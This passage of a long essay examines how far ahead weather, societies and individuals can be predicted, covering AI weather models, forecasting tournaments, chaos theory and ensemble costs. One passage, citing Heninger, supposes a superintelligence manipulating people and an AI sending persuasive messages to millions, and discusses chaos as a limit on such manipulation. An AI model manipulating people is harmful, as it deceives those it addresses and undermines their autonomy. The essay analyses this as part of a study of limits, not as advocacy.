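Training also takes much less computing than it did. Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026), in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, built a deliberately plain network with 204 million adjustable numbers and trained it in about six hours on 32 graphics processors. Tested on the weather of 2020, it matched GraphCast and had smaller errors than ECMWF's physics-based forecast up to ten days ahead. Training GraphCast took about four weeks on 32 chips of the same generation, more than a hundred times as long.

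Much of the AI models' efficiency comes from calculating less. Beucler and colleagues compared AI and physics-based climate models that run on similar hardware. The AI models seemed far more efficient for their grid spacing, but most of the advantage disappeared once the comparison allowed for their longer time steps. A physics-based model must take short steps to stay stable, whereas a network can advance six hours at a time. A network can also leave out variables and layers that the user does not need. One such network, ACE2, simulates the atmosphere about 130 times faster than the physics-based model it imitates and uses about 700 times less energy per simulated year.

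These figures leave out the computing needed to produce training data such as ERA5. Most AI forecasts also still start from conditions calculated by a physics-based assimilation system. Beucler and colleagues conclude that AI shifts the need for physics-based modelling without removing it. They also note that AI models can do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking extremes, which by definition are missing from the training data.

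### Where further training stops paying

In *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much additional training improved five well-known neural network designs, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. They trained the networks under the same conditions, using more than 430,000 processor-hours. The squared error of a six-hour forecast fell as a power of the amount of data a network had processed, counting repeats. Processing ten times as much data cut the squared error by a factor of between 2 and 3.2, depending on the design. For a fixed amount of computing, training a smaller network for longer generally worked better than training a larger one briefly.

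A tenfold increase in training therefore reduces the typical six-hour error by about 30 to 45%. This figure can't be compared directly with NOAA's third of a degree, which measures something different. Yu and colleagues started every forecast from ERA5 and compared the result with ERA5, so errors in measuring the current weather hardly counted. Their scaling laws describe how quickly training removes model error over a single step, but don't establish how many days of range the improvement adds.

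Subramanian and colleagues followed forecasts out to ten days. They trained networks of many sizes with amounts of computing power that differed by a factor of a thousand. Errors fell steadily at all lead times as computing power increased, though the gains began to flatten at the largest amounts. They then used the trend to predict how well two bigger networks would do with 5 and 37.5 times the most computing power used in the earlier runs. Both did worse than predicted.

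The most likely cause was a shortage of data. The training record held about 330,000 hourly snapshots of the atmosphere from 1979 to 2016, and the largest network went through it about 14 times. By then it was fitting patterns peculiar to those years. Constraining the network to reduce this narrowed the gap between its scores on weather it had trained on and weather it had not, but its accuracy still fell short of the trend.

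More computing power can produce more simulated weather, though not more records of past weather. Some developers already train networks on a mixture of simulations and reconstructions. Beucler and colleagues report that adding such data to the training of Aurora, a large network, improved its forecasts of many quantities, but that poorly matched data made some forecasts worse. A network trained on simulations also learns their errors, so the quality of the physics-based model limits how much the network can gain.

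### Networks on simple chaotic systems

Simple equations offer a cleaner test of machine learning, because researchers know the true rule and can generate as much data as they like. In 2018 Jaideep Pathak and colleagues trained a reservoir computer, a type of neural network, on simulated data from an equation that describes, among other things, flickering flame fronts. It forecast the system for about eight Lyapunov times without being given the equation. In 2023 William Gilpin compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 chaotic systems and found that the best large networks stayed accurate for up to about two dozen Lyapunov times.

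Under the horizon formula, a forecast can last ln(Δ/δ₀) Lyapunov times. Simulated data can specify a starting state to sixteen digits, which is enough for about 37. A network whose forecasts last two dozen has learned the rule remarkably well, but anyone who has the equations can forecast further on a laptop. The formula therefore does not support Balaji's description of some early results of this kind as predictability "beyond what dynamical systems theory would suggest".

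These experiments therefore test how well a network can replace unknown equations when the measurements are nearly perfect. Real measurements are much less precise. If the starting state is known to one part in a thousand, the formula gives a forecast limit of about seven Lyapunov times, however large the network. A long record of earlier measurements can help determine the starting state more precisely, as data assimilation does for the weather.

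### Range and price

AI has so far reduced the computing needed to run weather forecasts much more than it has extended their range. Mass credits machine learning with adding about one day of useful skill, bringing the best forecasts to about 12 days. That extra day equals about a decade of earlier progress. Human Progress' *Weather Forecasting Steps Forward with Europe's New AI System*, which reposts a press report, says that ECMWF's own AI system was about 20% more accurate on key predictions than the best conventional methods in an 18-month trial. Physics-based forecasting has also kept improving. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, upgrades in late 2024 gave its physics-based system the largest improvement in more than ten years.

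Some of the AI models' advantage comes from how forecasters score accuracy. A forecast that puts a storm in slightly the wrong place is penalised twice, once where the storm should have been and once where it wrongly appears. A network trained to minimise average error therefore learns to blur uncertain features, much as averaging an ensemble does. Subramanian and colleagues found that training their network over several steps reduced its errors at longer lead times but also made its forecasts smoother. A smoother forecast can score better than a single physics-based run without predicting the position of any storm more accurately.

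The old limit still applies to longer-range forecasts. Beucler and colleagues describe ChaosBench, a public benchmark on which models developed for ordinary weather forecasting often did worse than long-run statistics when predicting more than about ten days ahead.

Selz and colleagues expect perfect starting conditions to extend forecasts by four to five days. Each extra day has historically taken thirty to a hundred times as much computing power, so at that rate the full gain would require between a million and ten billion times as much as today. That is probably an underestimate, because decades of better satellites also contributed to past gains, and because each extra day should require a larger increase than the last as forecasts approach the limit.

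Beucler and colleagues describe newer neural networks that change how forecasts handle the starting state. Some, such as Aardvark Weather and GraphDOP, learn to forecast directly from observations, while others carry out data assimilation. These networks could reduce the computing needed for assimilation and might extract more information from existing measurements.

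## How far ahead social events and human behaviour can be predicted

Weather forecasters start from well-tested equations and can check their forecasts against the outcome every day. People who forecast elections, wars or careers have no such equations, and they often wait years for an outcome that happens only once. Their forecasts often fail, but failure alone doesn't show that the events are chaotic.

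### Whether societies are chaotic

Societies don't fit the strict definition of chaos well, because it requires fixed laws and variables that stay within limits. Economies grow, legislators and inventors keep changing the rules, and droughts and epidemics come from outside any model of politics or trade. Treating the whole planet as the system would bring in fixed physical laws and parts that are certainly chaotic, such as the weather, but it would not show that large social events are unpredictable. An asteroid with a chaotic orbit can disturb planets that stay predictable for a very long time. Similarly, the details of daily life could be chaotic while birth rates and borders are not. How far ahead large events can be predicted depends on whether small differences grow enough to change them, and how fast.

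Small differences sometimes do have large effects. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the 2000 American presidential election, by 537 votes. Jonathan Wand and colleagues estimated in 2001 that a confusing "butterfly ballot" in one county had led more than 2,000 supporters of Al Gore to vote for another candidate by mistake. In almost any other state, the same mistake would not have changed the result. An election magnifies a small difference once, if the result is close, whereas a chaotic system magnifies every small difference repeatedly, so the Florida example can't be used to estimate how fast small differences grow.

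To measure a Lyapunov exponent, a researcher follows two nearly identical states and measures how fast they separate. Lorenz could rerun his computer model from a slightly different starting point, but nobody can do this with a country, so the researcher has to search the historical record for two moments that nearly match. If the state has D independent variables and each must match to within about a tenth of its range, the record needs roughly 10ᴰ entries. Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle derived a requirement of this kind in 1992. Eighty years of monthly economic figures provide 960 entries, slightly fewer than the 1,000 needed for three variables.

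Shocks add to the difficulty because they make two matching moments diverge even in a system without chaos. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes the same problem in ecology, where an erratic animal population may be chaotic itself or may only be following a chaotic environment. William Brock and Chera Sayers tested American economic data for chaos in 1988 and found signs of nonlinear behaviour but only weak evidence of chaos.

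Without a measured exponent, nobody can use the horizon formula to calculate how far ahead a society is predictable. Researchers instead have to measure how fast real forecasts lose skill and then investigate why.

### Five ways a forecast can fail

A forecast made in January of who will win an election in November can be wrong for several reasons. Small differences may grow, as when a few hundred votes in an early primary decide which candidate attracts enough money to win the later ones. A shock may come from outside politics, such as an earthquake. The forecaster may lack data, because nobody has asked voters for their choice, even though most have already made it. The forecast may itself change the result, if it makes one side's supporters so confident that they stay at home. Or a scientist may discover something that nobody could have included in a forecast in January.

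All five problems look the same from outside, but they have different remedies. Finer measurement helps against the growth of small differences, though each further digit of precision extends the forecast by only a fixed amount of time. A bigger poll may supply all the missing data. A wider model can include some of the shocks. New discoveries and reactions to forecasts need more explanation, because meteorologists hardly ever have to deal with either.

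Publishing a forecast can make it wrong, because people react to it. Suppose that 90% of drivers would cross a certain bridge if they expected it to be empty, and that each ten-percentage-point rise in the forecast reduces the share who cross by six points. If the radio forecasts that a share p of drivers will cross, the share who do is 0.9 − 0.6p. After a forecast of 90%, only 36% cross, but a forecast of 56.25% comes true. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that there is always a forecast that stays correct after publication if the outcome has fixed limits and a small change in the forecast causes only a small change in behaviour.

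Public prediction therefore remains possible in principle even when people react to it, but the forecaster has to know how they will react. If the radio station used yesterday's traffic as today's forecast, its error would shrink by 40% a day. But if each ten-point rise in the forecast reduced actual traffic by twelve points, the error from this method would grow by 20% a day until it reached the limits of the system.

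AI Impacts suggests treating financial markets as "anti-inductive", meaning that people who find a pattern act on it and so destroy it. A trader who foresees that a share will cost $110 tomorrow buys it today, which pushes today's price towards $110. Prices then move mainly on news that nobody foresaw. A market can therefore be very hard to predict without being chaotic, and it becomes harder to predict as forecasters improve.

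In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper gave the classic argument that nobody can predict the course of history because it depends on future discoveries. The growth of knowledge strongly affects history, and nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. Popper applied this argument to calculating machines as well as to people.

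The argument applies best to the content of a discovery. People can still estimate when a discovery will come, although forecasters have done badly at that too. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In mid-2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems that year, and AI agents have since solved the Navier-Stokes problem.

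Popper's argument also doesn't rule out anticipating other people's discoveries by making them first. A machine with enough computing power might make a discovery in January that everyone else would make in June, and so anticipate some of June's news. Computing power may therefore help more with unforeseen discoveries than with any other cause of failed forecasts, but it does so by speeding up research.

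### Eight versions of the same pop chart

Historians see each event happen only once. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got round this by repeating the same small social process several times. They built a website, usually called Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. They recruited most of the visitors from a website for teenagers.

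The site assigned visitors to groups at random. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs, so their downloads gave a measure of each song's quality. The rest also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The site divided these visitors among eight separate "worlds" and showed them only the download counts from their own world. All the counts started at zero.

The eight charts differed, so quality alone did not decide success. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", by 52metro, which ranked 26th of the 48 songs in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another.

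Some difference between worlds was inevitable because each had different visitors. The researchers therefore measured how much a song's market share differed between each pair of worlds, and found that the average was larger than the difference between random halves of the group that saw no counts. In a second experiment, the site listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid, which made the counts harder to ignore. Hits became bigger, and the worlds differed more from one another than in the first experiment.

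Salganik and colleagues conclude that this unpredictability is inherent, and that knowing more about the songs or the participants could not remove it. This is true of knowledge about the participants as a group. A forecaster who knew every visitor's taste and the exact order in which they would arrive might have predicted the early downloads one by one, but no real forecaster knows anything close to that.

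A simple model suggests that copying also differs from chaos in that the outcome becomes easier to predict as time passes. Two songs start with one download each, and each new listener picks a song with probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. Before anyone arrives, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely for either song. Once each song has 50 downloads, its final share will typically be within about five percentage points of a half. Early choices affect the final share far more than later ones, so a forecaster who keeps watching soon knows roughly what it will be. In a chaotic system, however, new disturbances keep growing no matter how long the forecaster has watched.

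A false report of popularity can also become true. In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, published in 2008, Salganik and Watts reversed the chart so that new visitors saw the least popular songs listed as the most popular. Most songs then moved towards their false positions, although the very best eventually recovered.

The Music Lab experiment shows that outcomes can be unpredictable even when everyone chooses from the same songs under the same rules. The size of the effect may differ in real markets, where Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be much stronger because of advertising, reviews and the media.

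### Six years in the life of a family

The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well researchers could predict individual lives, using an American study that had followed several thousand families since the birth of a child around 2000. The organisers gave researchers nearly 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age nine. For half of the families, they also supplied six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's perseverance, the household's material hardship, whether the household had been evicted, whether a parent had been laid off, and whether a parent had taken part in job training. Researchers had to predict the same outcomes for the other half.

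Salganik, Lundberg and more than a hundred colleagues published the results in 2020. The 160 teams' methods ranged from sociological theory to machine learning. The organisers tested the predictions on families whose outcomes no team had seen, using the same kind of skill score that weather forecasters use. Predicting the average outcome for every family would score 0, and perfect predictions would score 1. The best entries scored about 0.2 for material hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well.

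A model that scores only 0.05 can still be useful if the event is rare. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that such scores are hard to compare between outcomes, because only 6% of the training families had experienced an eviction, against 21% for layoffs and 23% for job training. A model that sorted families into two equal groups, one with a 1% risk of eviction and the other with an 11% risk, would be valuable to a housing charity but would score only 0.044. The challenge is therefore strong evidence that nobody could tell which families would lose their homes, but weaker evidence that nobody could estimate the risk.

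Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families in depth to find out why the predictions failed. They divide the error into two parts. One part, learning error, arises because an algorithm has too few examples to find the best rule. The other would remain even with the best rule, because the recorded variables do not fully determine the outcome. Some important events, such as a death in the family, happen after the last variables are recorded. The survey also left out some factors and measured others only crudely.

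More families would reduce the learning error, and better surveys would supply some of the missing facts. The only errors that data from the first nine years could never remove come from events after the last interview, and those events may be shocks unrelated to chaos. Forty interviews are enough to identify these causes but not to measure how much each contributes. The challenge also had few families by the standards of modern machine learning, so its results don't show how well a model trained on millions of lives would do.

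### What experts can see, and how far

Neither Music Lab nor the Fragile Families Challenge tested how accuracy changes with lead time. The best-known evidence on this question comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, which made him wonder how useful their expertise was.

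Tetlock collected roughly 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts over nearly two decades and published the results in 2005. On average the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. Tetlock later wrote that their accuracy had declined towards chance by about five years ahead, and attributed such limits to the butterfly effect. His data show this decline but can't identify its cause, since any of the five causes of failure would produce it.

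From 2011 Tetlock helped run a forecasting tournament for thousands of volunteers, and called the top 2% or so "superforecasters". In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner report that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead.

That large gain might be hard to repeat. Suppose, for illustration, that errors grow exponentially and that ordinary forecasters start with an error half as large as a random guesser's. Superforecasters could then predict three times as far ahead as ordinary forecasters if their starting error were a quarter as large. To triple the range again, someone would need a starting error 1/64 as large as the superforecasters'.

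Some political facts change slowly enough that long-range forecasters have a better chance of predicting them. In 2023 Tetlock, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues published a study of experts who had estimated, in 1988 and 1997, the chances that particular countries would acquire nuclear weapons or that their borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and border forecasts lost accuracy faster as they looked further ahead.

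World politics therefore has no single prediction horizon. The specialists' advantage, however, depends on very few events. Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The advantage grew when they assumed that Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and vanished when they assumed that there had been a nuclear war.

### AI forecasters catch up

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially humans who work in teams and use simple automated tools. They argued that most of the remaining error in such forecasts is irreducible and that skilled people are already close to the limit. If they are right, computing power beyond what it takes to match a good human team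 would improve political forecasts very little.

AI forecasters have since been catching up with the best humans. ForecastBench, a public benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that the best language model score improved from 0.117 to 0.102 in about a year, which left it 0.017 behind superforecasters. The institute expected language models to match superforecasters in November 2026.

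AI systems likely matched superforecasters earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system also ranked above superforecasters on questions taken from prediction platforms, which more often require judgement about one-off events.

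However, the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and relies on a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams usually do better. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result.) It also cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. *The copier line* notes that the human score on platform questions is based on only 57 resolved questions. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a superforecaster adds that with new systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human mark by chance.

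Tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus avoid most of these problems. A team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions in the same season, and the bots cannot see the professionals' answers. To score the bots on a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the probability they gave the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of the result by 100. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20, which corresponds to giving the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. *FutureEval Spring Results* reported an average of −1.25 in early 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported −0.26 for the summer season, which corresponds to a probability about a quarter of one per cent lower, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck.

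Individual humans and bots have also become hard to tell apart by forecasting performance. In the spring, nine of the ten professionals would have finished above every bot, but in the summer only four would have. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported in September that an AI had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew his year-old claim that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

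Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, but only just. Bots now forecast about as well as a team of professionals, but not clearly better. This could happen if both were near a ceiling, but also if steadily improving bots were just passing the human level. The bots gained almost 19 points between mid-2025 and early 2026 and only one more by the summer, but that slowdown is too short to show a ceiling. Comparing bots with people also cannot show how far both are from the best possible forecast.

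Most tournaments mix politics with sport, prices and company news, so they do not test the prediction directly. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) reports political questions separately. All ten models tested did worse on those questions than market prices did, although developers have since released stronger models.

Tournament questions also differ from the ones a planner most needs to answer, which are about what will happen if they take a particular action. Alexander reports that about a year earlier AI forecasters had done significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that experts still rated them below the best superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to study conditional forecasting with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and replay the game from there. As in Music Lab,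 they can then see many outcomes from the same start.

### Whether the advantage shrinks at longer lead times

The AI results mostly concern the next few months. All the Metaculus questions in the spring 2026 season resolved between January and May. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) analysed a larger set of resolved Metaculus forecasts, half of which had horizons of less than 118 days.

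Within that range, AI forecasts get worse with lead time. *WorldReasoner* (2026) tested AI agents on past questions and let them search only documents from before the forecast date. The agents picked the right answer about 62 to 65% of the time early in a question's forecasting period, and about 77 to 80% of the time one day before the outcome.

Compared with market prices, however, AI does best at the longest lead times. Lee and colleagues tested their ten models at five points during each of 150 prediction markets. The best model's squared error was 17% smaller than the market's just after opening, but 83% larger just before closing. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) also found that some models beat the market at longer lead times and then fell behind as news arrived. This is probably because few people trade when a market opens, so early prices are easy to beat. The median market in Lee and colleagues'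 test lasted 89 days, so the earliest forecasts were typically made about three months ahead.

There is almost no evidence on forecasts made several years ahead. Nobody can score a 2026 system's five-year forecasts before 2031. Researchers can test it on past events instead, but its training data may contain the answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that papers claiming AI had beaten superforecasters relied on such retrospective tests. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have argued that extra intelligence helps less with long-term strategy than with short-term tasks, but no forecasting tournament has lasted long enough to test this.

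Human forecasting records may understate how predictable events are. *Time preference effects in forecasting* finds that people's preference for earlier rewards distorts their forecasts, and predicts that the distortion grows with lead time. For example, a question about whether something will happen by 2035 can resolve "yes" as early as next year, but can't resolve "no" until 2035. A forecaster who wants points soon therefore has a reason to overstate the probability.

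### Predicting one person

In his work for AI Impacts on predicting individuals, Jeffrey Heninger reports that single neurons and small networks of neurons can be chaotic, usually with a Lyapunov time of less than a second. He concludes that, wherever the brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second.

The horizon formula suggests a slightly longer limit, because a forecast can last for several Lyapunov times. If the Lyapunov time were half a second and the copy matched the brain to one part in a billion, the copy would follow the original for about ten seconds. Each further decimal digit of precision would add about a second. Both estimates therefore rule out exact prediction of a chaotic brain over days.

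It is much less certain how far chaos in neurons makes a person's actions unpredictable. Neurons can also behave non-chaotically, and researchers can seldom tell chaos from noise in recordings of the whole brain. A small difference in one neuron may average out among millions of others, or it may spread until it changes a decision. Variations in nerve timing may well decide a coin toss, but people rarely make important choices that way. Heninger and Johnson consider the general question unsolved, but they think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. They infer that this would make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people precisely and for long.

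Readers of their essay replied that useful prediction does not require a copy of the brain. One accepted that nobody could forecast a particular person's exact thoughts days ahead, but thought it unreasonable to expect that. Another pointed out that ordinary people already manipulate one another successfully. Heninger partly agrees. He suggests that, beyond the first second, rules of thumb about human behaviour may predict people better than a detailed simulation would, just as climate records predict the weather better than a simulation run too far ahead.

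Mobile phone records show how predictable routine behaviour can be. In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (2010), Chaoming Song, Albert-László Barabási and colleagues analysed the movements of 50,000 people over three months, locating each person every hour by the nearest phone mast. Given a typical person's past record, the uncertainty about their next location was about 0.8 bits, equivalent to choosing between 1.7 equally likely places. The researchers calculated that an ideal algorithm could predict the right location up to 93% of the time. Much of that accuracy comes from people staying at home or at work, and the algorithm would probably fail to predict the unusual trips that an observer might care about most.

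People can also make themselves harder to predict on purpose. Someone who expects an opponent to anticipate their choice can decide by tossing a coin, which works whether or not the brain is chaotic. An AI system might therefore predict shoppers and commuters well but do badly against a person trying to evade it.

Heninger's argument applies most strongly to plans that need a particular person to do an exact thing at a certain time. He gives the example of an AI whose remark slightly changes someone's tone of voice, which sets off a chain of events that ends in catastrophe. No amount of computing would let the AI predict that chain. But an AI could send the same persuasive message to a million people, and would need to know only roughly how many would respond.

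## What remains predictable beyond the horizon

Beyond the predictability horizon, forecasters can no longer predict a chaotic system's path, the particular sequence of states it will go through. They may still know the distribution, which is how likely each outcome is. Their position is often like that of someone who sends out a million identical messages and can foresee only the share of replies. *Predictability of Weather and Climate* (Palmer and Hagedorn, 2006) treats probabilities as the basic form of every weather and climate forecast, because the observations and the models are always uncertain.

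When a forecaster can no longer predict a system's exact path, its starting state still affects the probability of later events. This effect lasts until what *Committor Functions for Climate Phenomena at the Predictability Margin* (2021) calls the mixing time, after which the forecaster has only long-run averages. Before then, a forecaster may be unable to say whether an event will happen but still know that it is more likely than usual. For some starting states, small measurement errors hardly change the probability, so even a rough measurement gives a good estimate of it. For others, the probability itself is hard to predict.

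### The statistics of an attractor

A chaotic system's attractor is the set of states it keeps visiting once it has settled down. The attractor of Lorenz's three equations has two lobes, one for each direction in which the fluid can turn over. With ordinary measurements, nobody can predict which way the fluid will be turning 100 time units from now, but each direction has a probability of one half. Reversing the signs of X and Y leaves the equations unchanged, so neither direction can be more common in the long run.

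Mathematicians call such a set of long-run probabilities an invariant measure, because running the system forward does not change it. In the doubling map, the invariant measure is an even spread from 0 to 1. If x is equally likely to be anywhere in that range now, it still will be after the next step. For example, the numbers that land between 0.2 and 0.3 come from two ranges, 0.10 to 0.15 and 0.60 to 0.65, which together are just as wide.

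These statistics often stay accurate despite errors that ruin a forecast of the path. *The predictability problem in systems with an uncertainty in the evolution law* states that in chaotic systems generally, as in the randomly nudged doubling map, a slightly wrong model can match almost any true path if it starts from a slightly different point. So although the model follows the wrong path from any given start, it usually visits each state about as often as the true system does.

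Conserved quantities also remain predictable after the path no longer is. After twelve bounces on Heninger's frictionless pinball table, nobody knows where the ball is heading, but it is still moving at its launch speed because nothing has taken energy from it. Three stars keep the same total energy and angular momentum however chaotic their orbits become. The Earth exchanges energy with space, so its energy can change, but only by the difference between what it absorbs and what it gives off. If the planet absorbs more sunlight than it gives off as heat, it has to warm up, whatever the weather does.

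### Two kinds of predictability

Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, divided climate prediction into two kinds. Predictions of the first kind describe how the statistics of the weather will change from now on, for example whether the next winter will be colder than normal. Predictions of the second kind describe how the statistics would differ under other outside conditions, such as twice as much carbon dioxide in the air, and do not depend on the order in which states of the atmosphere occur. *Reservoir Computing as a Tool for Climate Predictability Studies* (2021) explains that scientists now define the two kinds slightly differently, by whether the skill comes from knowing the starting state (the first kind) or the outside influences (the second).

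The seasons are the most familiar example of the second kind. Nobody in London in December can forecast the weather for 10 July, but anyone can predict that July will be warmer, because the tilt of the Earth will bring more sunlight. Projections of global warming rest on the same principle, so the two-week limit on forecasting particular days does not rule them out. But they also need outside conditions as an input. Lorenz pointed out that calculating the effect of doubled carbon dioxide predicts the future only if someone also predicts that carbon dioxide will double, and that depends on what people do.

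Lorenz also noticed that success with the first kind of prediction makes the second kind harder. If the current state of the ocean makes the next ten years predictably warm, a ten-year simulation started from that state would give misleading long-run statistics, because those years are not typical. The simulation has to continue after its starting state has stopped mattering, which takes more computing for a system with a longer memory.

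### Slow oceans and the El Niño of 2026

Lorenz's main candidate for a source of long memory was sea surface temperature, which changes much more slowly than the air above it. If a warm patch of ocean makes certain kinds of weather more common, a forecaster can predict that shift in the odds for as long as the warm patch itself is predictable. The ocean resembles the slowly rotating part of Cecconi and colleagues' system. That part stayed predictable long after the chaotic part that disturbed it had become unpredictable.

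Beucler and colleagues call the range from about two to six weeks ahead a "predictability desert", because the state of the atmosphere no longer helps forecasts much and the ocean does not yet dominate. Forecasts in this range have improved only modestly. The neural network FuXi-S2S extended useful forecasts of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a pulse of rain and wind that travels east through the tropics, from about 30 days to 36.

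Forecasts of El Niño reach much further ahead. El Niño is a warming of the central and eastern tropical Pacific that returns every two to seven years and shifts rainfall around the world. It builds over months, as weaker trade winds and warmer water reinforce each other. In March 2026, before El Niño began, IRI's *ENSO Forecast* (2026), from a climate institute at Columbia University, put the chance of El Niño conditions late in the year at 72 to 80%.

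A month later, ECMWF ran its seasonal model many times from slightly different starting conditions. In these runs, the central Pacific in September was 1.7 to 3.3 °C warmer than normal, Stockdale (2026) reports in *How confident should we be in a prediction of El Niño?*. The actual figure was 2.84 °C, according to IRI, though ECMWF and IRI define "normal" by different periods, which can shift the result by up to a quarter of a degree. Keating (2026), in *‘Simply staggering’*, describes the September figure as the highest monthly value since records began in the mid-1800s.

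Forecasters had good reason to expect an exceptionally warm Pacific five months ahead, even though nobody could forecast the weather of a single September day that far in advance. WMO's *Record-breaking El Niño set to continue until at least March 2027* (2026) reports that aid agencies used such forecasts to prepare for floods and droughts. The Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO Diagnostic Discussion* (2026) warns that even a very strong El Niño makes its usual effects more likely without guaranteeing them.

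One success is weak evidence of skill, and similar forecasts have failed. In March 2017 ECMWF's model pointed to a likely El Niño, but by winter the Pacific had cooled into the opposite phase, La Niña. Stockdale calls this the model's worst March forecast in 33 years, and says today's systems do no better when run from the same starting point. The tropical Pacific is hardest to predict from March to May, so forecasts that span those months are the least certain.

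Tests over many years give a better measure. Researchers usually count El Niño forecasts as useful while their correlation with the observed temperatures stays above 0.5, which means they account for about a quarter of the variation in those temperatures. *Distillation of CNN Ensemble Results for Enhanced Long-Term Prediction* (2025) reports that most operational systems lose skill steeply beyond 12 months. *Diffusion Models Bridge Deep Learning and Physics in ENSO Forecasting* (2025) describes a neural network whose forecasts for 1980 to 2021 kept a correlation above 0.5 up to 26 months ahead, though its skill fell after 2000.

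El Niño forecasts can take very little computing. The network in *Long-term prediction of ENSO with physics-guided Deep Echo State Networks* (2026) trains in seconds on an ordinary processor, and its forecast skill stayed above 0.5 for at least 16 months. *Predictability of El Niño from Delayed Observations* (2026) reports that forecasts up to six months ahead stopped improving once the model had four to six present and past observations, and that more complicated nonlinear models did no better overall. A planner who needs only the likely temperature of the Pacific therefore has little use for a supercomputer, but estimating the odds of a particular flood or heatwave takes far more computing.

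### What an ensemble costs

Forecasters can use computing power to estimate probabilities. In an ensemble forecast, they run a model many times from slightly different starting states, all consistent with the measurements, and count the runs in which an event happens. If it happens in 15 of 50 runs, they estimate its probability at 30%.

Chance affects the count, as it does in an opinion poll. If the event's true probability in the model is p, and N runs are independent of one another, the estimate will typically be wrong by

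√(p(1 − p)/N)

For a probability of 30%, this sampling error is 6.5 percentage points with 50 runs and 0.65 points with 5,000. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many runs.

Rare events take more runs to estimate. An error of half a percentage point hardly matters for a 30% chance of rain, but it makes an estimate useless if the true probability is one in a thousand. For a rare event with probability p, the error after N runs, as a fraction of p, is about 1/√(pN), so keeping it to 10% takes about 100/p runs. An event with a probability of one in a hundred needs roughly 10,000 runs, and one with a probability of one in a million needs 100 million. These figures are for plain random sampling. Methods that concentrate the runs on paths leading towards the rare event can sometimes manage with far fewer.

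Weather services use ensembles of up to 100 runs. *Huge Ensembles Part I* (Mahesh, 2024) describes ensembles of 1,000 to 10,000 runs as infeasible with physics-based models, but a neural network is fast enough to produce them. *Huge Ensembles Part II* (2024) reports an ensemble of 7,424 neural network forecasts started from each day of summer 2023. Each forecast covered 15 days, so the total was about 28,000 simulated years of weather.

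The team wanted to study extreme heatwaves, such as those more than three standard deviations above the average temperature. If temperatures follow a bell curve, about one day in 740 is that hot. At that rate, a hundred runs would most likely contain no example. The 7,424 runs would contain about ten, so the estimated probability would still typically be wrong by about a third.

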